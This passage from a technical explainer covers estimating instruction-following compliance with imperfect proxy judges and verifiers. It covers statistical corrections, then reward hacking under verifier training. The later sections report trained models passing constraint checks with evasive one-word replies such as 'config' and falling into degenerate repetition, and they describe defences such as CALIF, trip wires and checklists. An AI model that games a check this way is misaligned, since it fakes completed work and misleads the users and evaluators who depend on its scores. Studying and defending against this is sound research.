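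Lee and colleagues refine this interval for small samples by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels, so that a proxy with no mistakes in 15 labelled responses doesn't count as perfect. In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 scored responses, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval that ignored the proxy's mistakes almost never did.

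The number of labels a builder needs depends heavily on the pass rate. Lee and colleagues say that when the proxy in the table accepts 30% of responses, about 200 labels, half of them compliant, are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But their published formula gives a width of 13 points for 200 labels, and about 360 are needed to get below 10. A 30% pass rate is also an unusually easy case. It implies no compliance at all, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. At a pass rate of 66%, the same width requires almost 600 labels.

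The builder can use somewhat fewer labels by choosing the right mix of compliant and non-compliant responses. When most responses comply, the proxy's sensitivity matters more than its specificity. For a pass rate of 84%, Lee and colleagues' rule would divide 200 labels into about 150 compliant responses and 50 non-compliant ones. Nobody knows which responses comply until people read them, so this is mainly practical for a builder who already has labelled responses.

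A corrected proxy can be less precise than the human labels alone, so this is worth checking before making the correction. In the example, the 200 human labels give an estimate of 60%, give or take 6.8 points, which is more precise than the corrected proxy. If the proxy's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can't beat the labels alone at any true compliance rate unless both exceed about 85%. At a true rate of 90%, both must exceed about 93%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on users' votes between chatbots and found that none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

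The correction also fails when the proxy gives every response the same verdict. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper about AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures, and notes that the formula then can't put any limit on the true failure rate. Only human labels can.

### When the proxy treats two models differently

The correction so far assumes that the proxy makes mistakes at the same rate on the calibration set as on the responses being scored. Suppose two models both comply 70% of the time. The proxy's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for model A and 0.5 for model B, perhaps because B's failures are more polished. The builder calibrates the proxy on A's responses and applies the correction to both models.

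| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Raw pass rate | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| After the shared correction | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The correction fixes A's score but makes B's less accurate, and the false gap grows from 6 points to 10. Calibrating on a mixture of both models' responses wouldn't help. With an average specificity of 0.6, the corrected rates would be 64% and 76%, and the gap would be 12 points.

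Applying the same correction to every model divides the gap between any two models' pass rates by *J*. This enlarges every gap, whether or not it reflects a real difference in compliance, and it can't fix the order of two models that the raw scores rank wrongly.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out the size of this error. Let Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ be the proxy's sensitivity and specificity on the model being scored, minus the values on the model used for calibration. Then

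error = (*θ*Δ*q*₁ − (1 − *θ*)Δ*q*₀)/*J*

where *J* is the value from the calibration model. For model B, this is (0 + 0.3 × 0.2)/0.6 = 0.10, the ten points in the table.

Fiedler studied the problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so the true accuracies were known. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The same statistics apply to compliance, although these tasks test knowledge.

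The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen 2.5.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

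In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction nearly tripled this false deficit and gave an interval far from the true difference. The main cause was a difference in the judge's sensitivity. It rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen 2.5's.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and checking the difference, Δ*J*, before sharing a correction between models. In biology, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the difference clearly excluded zero, so the builder would have seen a reason not to share a correction. In maths, the interval included zero, yet applying the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead when the models were practically tied. A Δ*J* whose interval includes zero therefore doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially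 when two models are close.

Raw scores can also give the right gap by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The raw gap was almost exactly right, even though both scores were more than twice the true accuracies.

Separate corrections avoid the bias, but they can be too noisy to use, as the biology interval shows. Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ranked six chatbots and compared the ranking with one based on users' votes. With 10% of the votes used for calibration, correcting Gemini 3 Flash's scores raised the share of trials with a perfect ranking from 0% to 37%. For GPT-4.1, whose raw scores were already good, the correction lowered that share from 86% to 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its share from 61% to 75%.

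If the goal is only to compare two models, it may be simpler to have people compare their responses directly. In the case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the corrected estimate's interval was too wide for it to replace direct paired ratings.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need the proxy's sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the proxy's pass rate is from the human one on a labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the pass rate on all the other responses:

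estimate = proxy's pass rate on the unlabelled responses − (proxy's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people accept 60% of 200 randomly chosen responses and the proxy accepts 66% of the same 200. If the proxy accepts 65% of the remaining responses, the estimate of true compliance is 65 − 6 = 59%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and adjusts it by a fraction *λ* of the difference between the two proxy rates:

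estimate = people's rate on the sample + *λ* × (proxy's rate on the rest − proxy's rate on the sample)

When there are many unlabelled responses, the best value of *λ* is *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.64 in this example, and the estimate is 60 − 0.64 = 59.4%. For a useless proxy, *J* and *λ* are both zero, and the estimate is the one from the human labels alone. This fallback is the main advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by *J* and becomes unstable as *J* approaches zero.

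*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies those formulas to the running example, with 200 random labels, true compliance of 60% and unlimited unlabelled responses.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.8 points |
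| PPI++ | ± 5.3 points |

With PPI++, the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 325 labels used alone. This gain is useful, though perhaps smaller than a builder might expect from unlimited proxy verdicts.

A weak judge barely reduces the number of labels needed. Chen and colleagues took votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots and kept a tenth of them, 41 to 49 per pair, as labels. The judges had *J* values of only 0.14 to 0.46, and the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The same labels without any judge would have given intervals of roughly 25 points, so the judges contributed essentially nothing.

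PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's tests. In maths, it estimated Gemma 3's lead at −0.9 points, close to the truth, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true value. With such a low *J*, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and these probably happened to suit Gemma 3 better than the rest did. The estimates with the other judge used the same labels and were too high by a similar amount.

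The method is reliable only if the labelled sample represents the responses being scored. Suppose a builder measures the 6-point difference on a model that complies 60% of the time, then applies it to a new model whose true rate is 90%. The proxy passes 84% of the new model's responses, and subtracting 6 points gives 78%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 84%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 90% if the proxy's error rates were the same for both models. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

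Fiedler shows that PPI++, when adapted to use labels from another model, becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, so adapting it doesn't solve the problem. For comparing models, it is safer to label a random sample of each model's responses and apply PPI++ to each model separately.

### When the sample depends on the proxy's verdict

Builders often choose responses for labelling based on the proxy's decisions, so that they see enough of the ones it rejected. Hida and colleagues sampled their endings this way. In an invented example of the same size, people find that 23 of 25 accepted responses and 8 of 20 rejected ones comply, and the proxy accepts 87% of all responses.

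Simply pooling the sample gives 31 compliant responses out of 45, or 69%. That is far too low, because rejections make up 44% of the sample but only 13% of all responses. The solution is to work out the compliance rate for each verdict and weight it by how common that verdict is:

0.87 × 23/25 + 0.13 × 8/20 = 0.80 + 0.05 ≈ 0.85

The estimated compliance rate is 85%. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels from a random sample, weighting the rates this way is as precise as PPI++ with the best *λ*. With a sample like this one, the weights also correct for the overrepresentation of rejected responses.

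The same problem affects sensitivity and specificity. In the raw sample, sensitivity is 23/31, or 74%, and specificity is 12/14, or 86%. After weighting, they are 94% and 53%, so a proxy that looked strict turns out to be lenient. Putting the unweighted figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a compliance rate of 121%. This is impossible, so the error is easy to spot, but a less extreme sample would give a wrong figure that looked believable.

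The 85% estimate has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way if the pass rate comes from 333 responses. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted group, because it has 87% of the weight. Labelling 35 accepted and 10 rejected responses would have narrowed the interval by about a point on each side. Whatever the split, the builder has to choose responses at random within each group, because picking the most interesting rejections would bias the estimate in a way that no weighting can fix.

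### What to report with a proxy score

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a correction. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The paper gives the calibration counts (GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones). Its intervals allow for errors in the two accuracy rates estimated from these counts and for the fact that many pairs come from the same paper. It states that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

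Combining this with Miller's and Fiedler's recommendations, a report of a proxy score should include:

- the raw pass rate, the number of responses and, if questions share a passage, the number of passages
- the exact version of the proxy and the criterion that the human labellers used
- how many responses people labelled, which models wrote them, and whether the sample was random or depended on the proxy's verdict
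- the counts behind the sensitivity and specificity, not just the percentages
- the corrected estimate, the method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels
- for a comparison, the paired difference with its own interval, and *J* for each model

If *J* is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

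A short report of the invented example might read: "The proxy accepted 87% of 333 responses. People read random samples of 25 accepted and 20 rejected responses, and found that 23 of the accepted and 8 of the rejected ones complied. We estimate true compliance at 85%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 95%." If two models were measured separately this way, their estimates would have to differ by about 14 points for the gap to be clearly more than luck.

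## Training and choosing models by the proxy score

A correction for a proxy's mistakes works only while new responses resemble those in the calibration set. Training a model on the proxy's score breaks this condition, because it changes how the model writes and can favour the responses that the proxy wrongly accepts.

Developers usually train on a proxy through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to each prompt, the proxy assigns each one a score, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Verifiers are popular because they need almost no compute. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

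Suppose the caretaker asks for a full-page notice in which no word appears more than four times. Suppose also that full notices meet this limit 20% of the time, one-word replies always meet it, and the model initially gives a one-word reply 1% of the time. Training weights each kind of response by how often it passes, so the ratio of one-word replies to full notices grows fivefold each round.

| Rounds of training | One-word replies | Pass rate | True compliance | Verifier's specificity |
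|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% | 94% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% | 39% |

The verifier's code stays the same, but its specificity falls sharply because the model increasingly fails in a way the code can't detect. Anyone choosing among these four versions by pass rate would pick the one that complies least often. In real training, the full notices also come to meet the limit more often, so the decline is usually less extreme.

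*Ask to Learn* (2019), a paper on question generation, notes that models often overfit the metrics used as rewards, so their scores improve while the text gets worse.

### Passing the check without answering

Yoon and colleagues tested whether leading models still answer the request when they meet IFBench's unusual constraints. They gave the models each request with and without its constraint. A program checked whether each response met the constraint, and three judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request. The models answered well without the constraints. Adding them lowered the quality of the answers, and the drop was largest for the models with the highest constraint scores.

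In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this 2.00, but it counted as a full success because it met the constraint. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard reports only the constraint score, so someone using it to choose a model wouldn't see the drop in quality.

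The comparison between models isn't strong evidence of hacking by itself. The judges rated each response against the request alone, so a model that ignored an awkward constraint could give its usual answer and score well. Some constraints also make it hard to give a good answer. The DeepSeek example is stronger evidence, because a full explanation can easily contain five numbers.

### What training on verifier scores does

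Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but answered requests less well. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the verifier rewards caused the decline.

Their own training experiment is better evidence. It covered five settings: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained the models on about 95,000 prompts and rewarded each response by the share of constraints it met. The average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but answer quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

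Two of the published responses passed a program's check without properly answering the prompt. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The trained model put the marks in front of the four names and defined none of them. The other prompt asked what a piece of code does, with no word repeated more than five times, and the model's whole response was "config".

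Obeying a constraint can make an answer worse, but this doesn't explain the whole decline in answer quality after training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model met the constraints only after training, but it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met them. In the second group, the model had been able to write a better response that also met the constraints.

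Goldstein and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the set of training constraints released with IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, while its score on AdvancedIF, which has expert-written checklists, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%. The median response to prompts held out of training shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses earned a reward of at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, the model replied "China" and received the full reward.

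### The part that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The probability of a response, given both the request and the constraints, is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints. The second, *p*(*y* | *x*), is how likely the response would be if the user had sent only the request. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

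A verifier's reward covers only the first factor. The reply "config" and a full explanation of the code can both stay within the limit on repeated words, so they earn the same reward. The second factor should separate them, because a model asked only to explain the code would hardly ever reply "config".

Rewarding the second factor too can teach a model to repeat itself. Yoon and colleagues measure this factor as ℓ, the average log-likelihood of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) under the original model, given only the request. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text, and perplexity is based on the same kind of average. When they added a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) to any response that met at least one constraint, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677,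 and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%.

This bonus doesn't quite follow from Bayes' rule, which uses the total log-likelihood, while Yoon and colleagues use the average. A 200-token answer averaging −1.25 per token totals −250, and an evasive five-token reply averaging −5 totals −25, so using the total could favour the evasive reply. Averaging removes the advantage of being short but rewards long repetition. Bayes' rule shows that something is missing from the verifier's reward, but not that average likelihood is a good substitute for it.

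### A bonus with an upper limit

Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model responds to each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. Yoon and colleagues compute the average log-likelihood of both responses given the request alone, and call the results ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. Normally ℓ₀ is the lower of the two. The reward for a new response then depends on its own value, ℓ:

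- If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the response gets the ordinary verifier reward.
- If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it gets the verifier reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- If ℓ is above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.6 and ℓ₁ is −0.9, and three responses all meet the only constraint. An evasive response at −5 scores 1, a normal one at −1.2 scores 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 scores 0. The evasive response misses only the 0.1 bonus, but that can be enough for training to favor the normal one, because the training method scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all kept answer quality close to its starting level.

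The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint score | Answer quality | Average ℓ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
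| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The model goes back to short, evasive replies without the lower limit, and its responses get longer and worse without the upper one.

Across all five settings, CALIF raised the average constraint score to 34.64 and left answer quality at 4.59. It kept about 43% of the gain from verifier rewards alone. Some of the remaining gain came from replies like "config", so losing it matters little.

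Developers more often guard against this kind of drift with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when a model moves away from its original behaviour. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to restore answer quality for Qwen3-1.7B, the constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF kept much more of the gain and needs no extra judge. But it assumes that the original model answers requests well, because it sets its limits from that model's responses.

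### How far the judges' scores matter

All of these quality ratings come from judge models, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. In the training experiments, the only judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was instructed to give one rating covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Verifier training made responses much shorter, and a judge with those instructions could mark down a short answer that a user would find adequate.

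A preference for length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge gave its lowest average, 1.91, to the version that wrote the longest responses. Much of the other evidence doesn't depend on a judge. The drop in length and the repetition were measured by counting, Goldstein and colleagues found similar shrinkage in a different model, and anyone can see that "config" doesn't explain a function.

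Yoon and colleagues also had the judge compare CALIF's responses with those from verifier-only training, presenting them in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222, with the rest counted as ties. This helps rule out effects of the rating scale and presentation order, but not a bias that affects both the judge's ratings and its comparisons.

The benchmarks AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench provide a broader test because they also include requirements that code can't check. Across the three, CALIF raised scores over the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training raised them in 14. Verifier-only training didn't harm every model equally, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning improved on six of its nine measures after it.

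It therefore seems safe to conclude that verifier rewards made answers worse in these experiments, but the size of the decline is uncertain. CALIF's score of 4.59, against an original 4.51, shows that quality held roughly steady, but such a small difference is poor evidence that it rose.

### Adding another check to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen hacking in 2025. One of their trained models answered a word problem about a flower shop with nothing but the required keywords, in bold, over and over. They responded by adding a general preference reward model. For a prompt with one constraint, their combined reward works like this:

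| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Meets the constraint, preference score above 7 | 2 |
| Meets the constraint, preference score of 7 or less | 0.5 |
| Breaks the constraint | 0 |

The table also shows a weakness. An evasive response that passes still earns more than a helpful one that narrowly breaks the constraint.

Adding the reward model protected general quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, but lost most of the improvement in following constraints. Before training, the model scored 33.5 on AlpacaEval and 25.5 on IFBench. After training on verifier rewards alone, it scored 21.3 and 44.6, and with the combined reward it scored 31.6 and 30. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good balance, which is reasonable for someone who wants a general assistant but less so for someone who needs strict formats.

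A preference score measures whether a response is generally good. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead used a judge model to check whether the response did what the user actually wanted. A response earns a reward only if it passes this check, called IntentCheck, and all the verifiers.

Guo and colleagues also wrote *trip wires*, prompts that invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`", and a program looks for responses that just copy the placeholder. Other trip wires catch dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. They kept these results out of the reward so that training couldn't teach the model to avoid detection.

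IntentCheck reduced the share of trip wires that caught a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. When Guo and colleagues trained on program checks alone, the rate reached 65.74%. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, above the 87.43% of their best model trained with it, but it took far more shortcuts, so someone choosing by IFEval score would have picked the wrong version. The trip wires cover only four kinds of shortcut, so a low rate doesn't rule out others.

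A judge can also cover constraints that code can't check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, used programs for length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, for the rest. The reward is the average of the two verdicts. They tested several versions on an early form of Tülu 3:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 63% |
| Programs only | 74.7% | 59% |
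| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 72% |
| Programs and Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason first | 76.9% | 71% |

Rewarding only the constraints that programs could check raised the score on IFEval, which is also checked by programs, but lowered it on CFBench, which covers a much wider range of constraints. This isn't a fair test of verifier rewards in general, because almost 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge and so went unrewarded. Combining program and judge rewards also raised the AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, so general answers don't seem to have suffered. Peng and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking directly, but they observed that rewards grew fastest when the judge checked everything, and suggested that a judge may be easier to exploit than code.

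Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a bonus from a judge model. On Qwen3-4B with reasoning, using a stronger judge model led to answers that were rated higher for quality (5.32 against CALIF's 4.95) but had a lower constraint score (41.00 against 43.33). The judge baseline had an advantage on quality because its reward used the same rating prompt as the final test.

### Checklists as rewards

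Another approach is to include the request itself in the checks. Goldstein and colleagues did this with LIFT-Train, where most of the reward depends on requirements for what each section of a document must contain. Training on it kept the median response between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. Scores rose only slightly on AdvancedIF, from 39.2% to 40.1%, and on IFBench, from 27.0% to 27.8%. The score on their own benchmark almost doubled, but that is weak evidence because the benchmark uses the same scoring as the training reward.

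Their judge was also lenient, accepting 45 of 78 responses that people had marked as breaking a requirement. A model under enough training pressure could learn to produce more of these responses, so a judge's specificity is especially important when its verdicts are used as rewards.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan and colleagues, uses a separate checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions. A large model scores a response on each checklist item from 0 to 100, averaging over 25 attempts, and a program also checks the item where possible. The response with the higher weighted average counts as the better of two, and a smaller model learns from these pairs.

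In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. To prevent this, the researchers added one item to every checklist and gave it the highest possible weight. A response satisfies the item if it addresses the request directly, contains no off-topic material, and has a suitable tone.

The table compares checklists with two existing reward models. One column gives accuracy on the hardest chat category of RewardBench, which tests how well an evaluator picks the better of two existing responses. The other columns give scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training.

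| Evaluator used for training | RewardBench, hard chat | IFEval, strict | FollowBench, full passes | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 72.5 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-27B | 89.9 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

Skywork-27B was the best at judging existing responses, but training on its choices made the model worse at following constraints, even though it produced by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Checklists were the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks in the study, though the gain in strict IFEval accuracy was negligible.

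This form of training should also leave less room for hacking the proxy score. The model learns from pairs of responses that the original model wrote beforehand, so it can't try new responses during training and learn which ones score higher. The results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model can do this.

### What training against a selector would probably do

No one seems to have published an attempt to train a model against a selector like that of Hida and colleagues, who used theirs only for evaluation. The nearest case is *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020), which trains a summarizer with a reward that combines ROUGE with a score from a question-answering model. That model reads the generated summary and answers multiple-choice questions, and the reward is higher when it gives the correct answers high probabilities.

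The question-answering model reads the generated summary instead of choosing it from a set of options. The summary therefore can't score well just because three wrong options are worse, which is a real risk with generated story endings.

The story selector's known weaknesses suggest other problems with training on its score. Its input doesn't include the ten-word limit, so its score wouldn't stop endings from getting longer. It works almost as well without the story, so endings that contradict the plot could earn full rewards. If it gives higher scores to endings that repeat words from the question, as seems likely, training would encourage more repetition. For the question about Cindy's crops, a trained model might begin every ending with "The most positive outcome for Cindy's crops was".

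The score also has little room left to measure real improvement, since Mistral-7B already scores slightly above the human endings without any training on the selector. Further gains would probably come mostly from learning the selector's preferences.

If the selector instead had to identify the question from the ending, repeating the question would raise the score even more, because the selector could match the repeated words.

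Someone who still wanted to train on a selector could add a program that checks the word limit. The distractors could include the model's own endings to other questions and endings that contradict the story. People would need to judge a new sample of endings from the trained model to find out whether the training worked, since the selector's old error rates would no longer apply.
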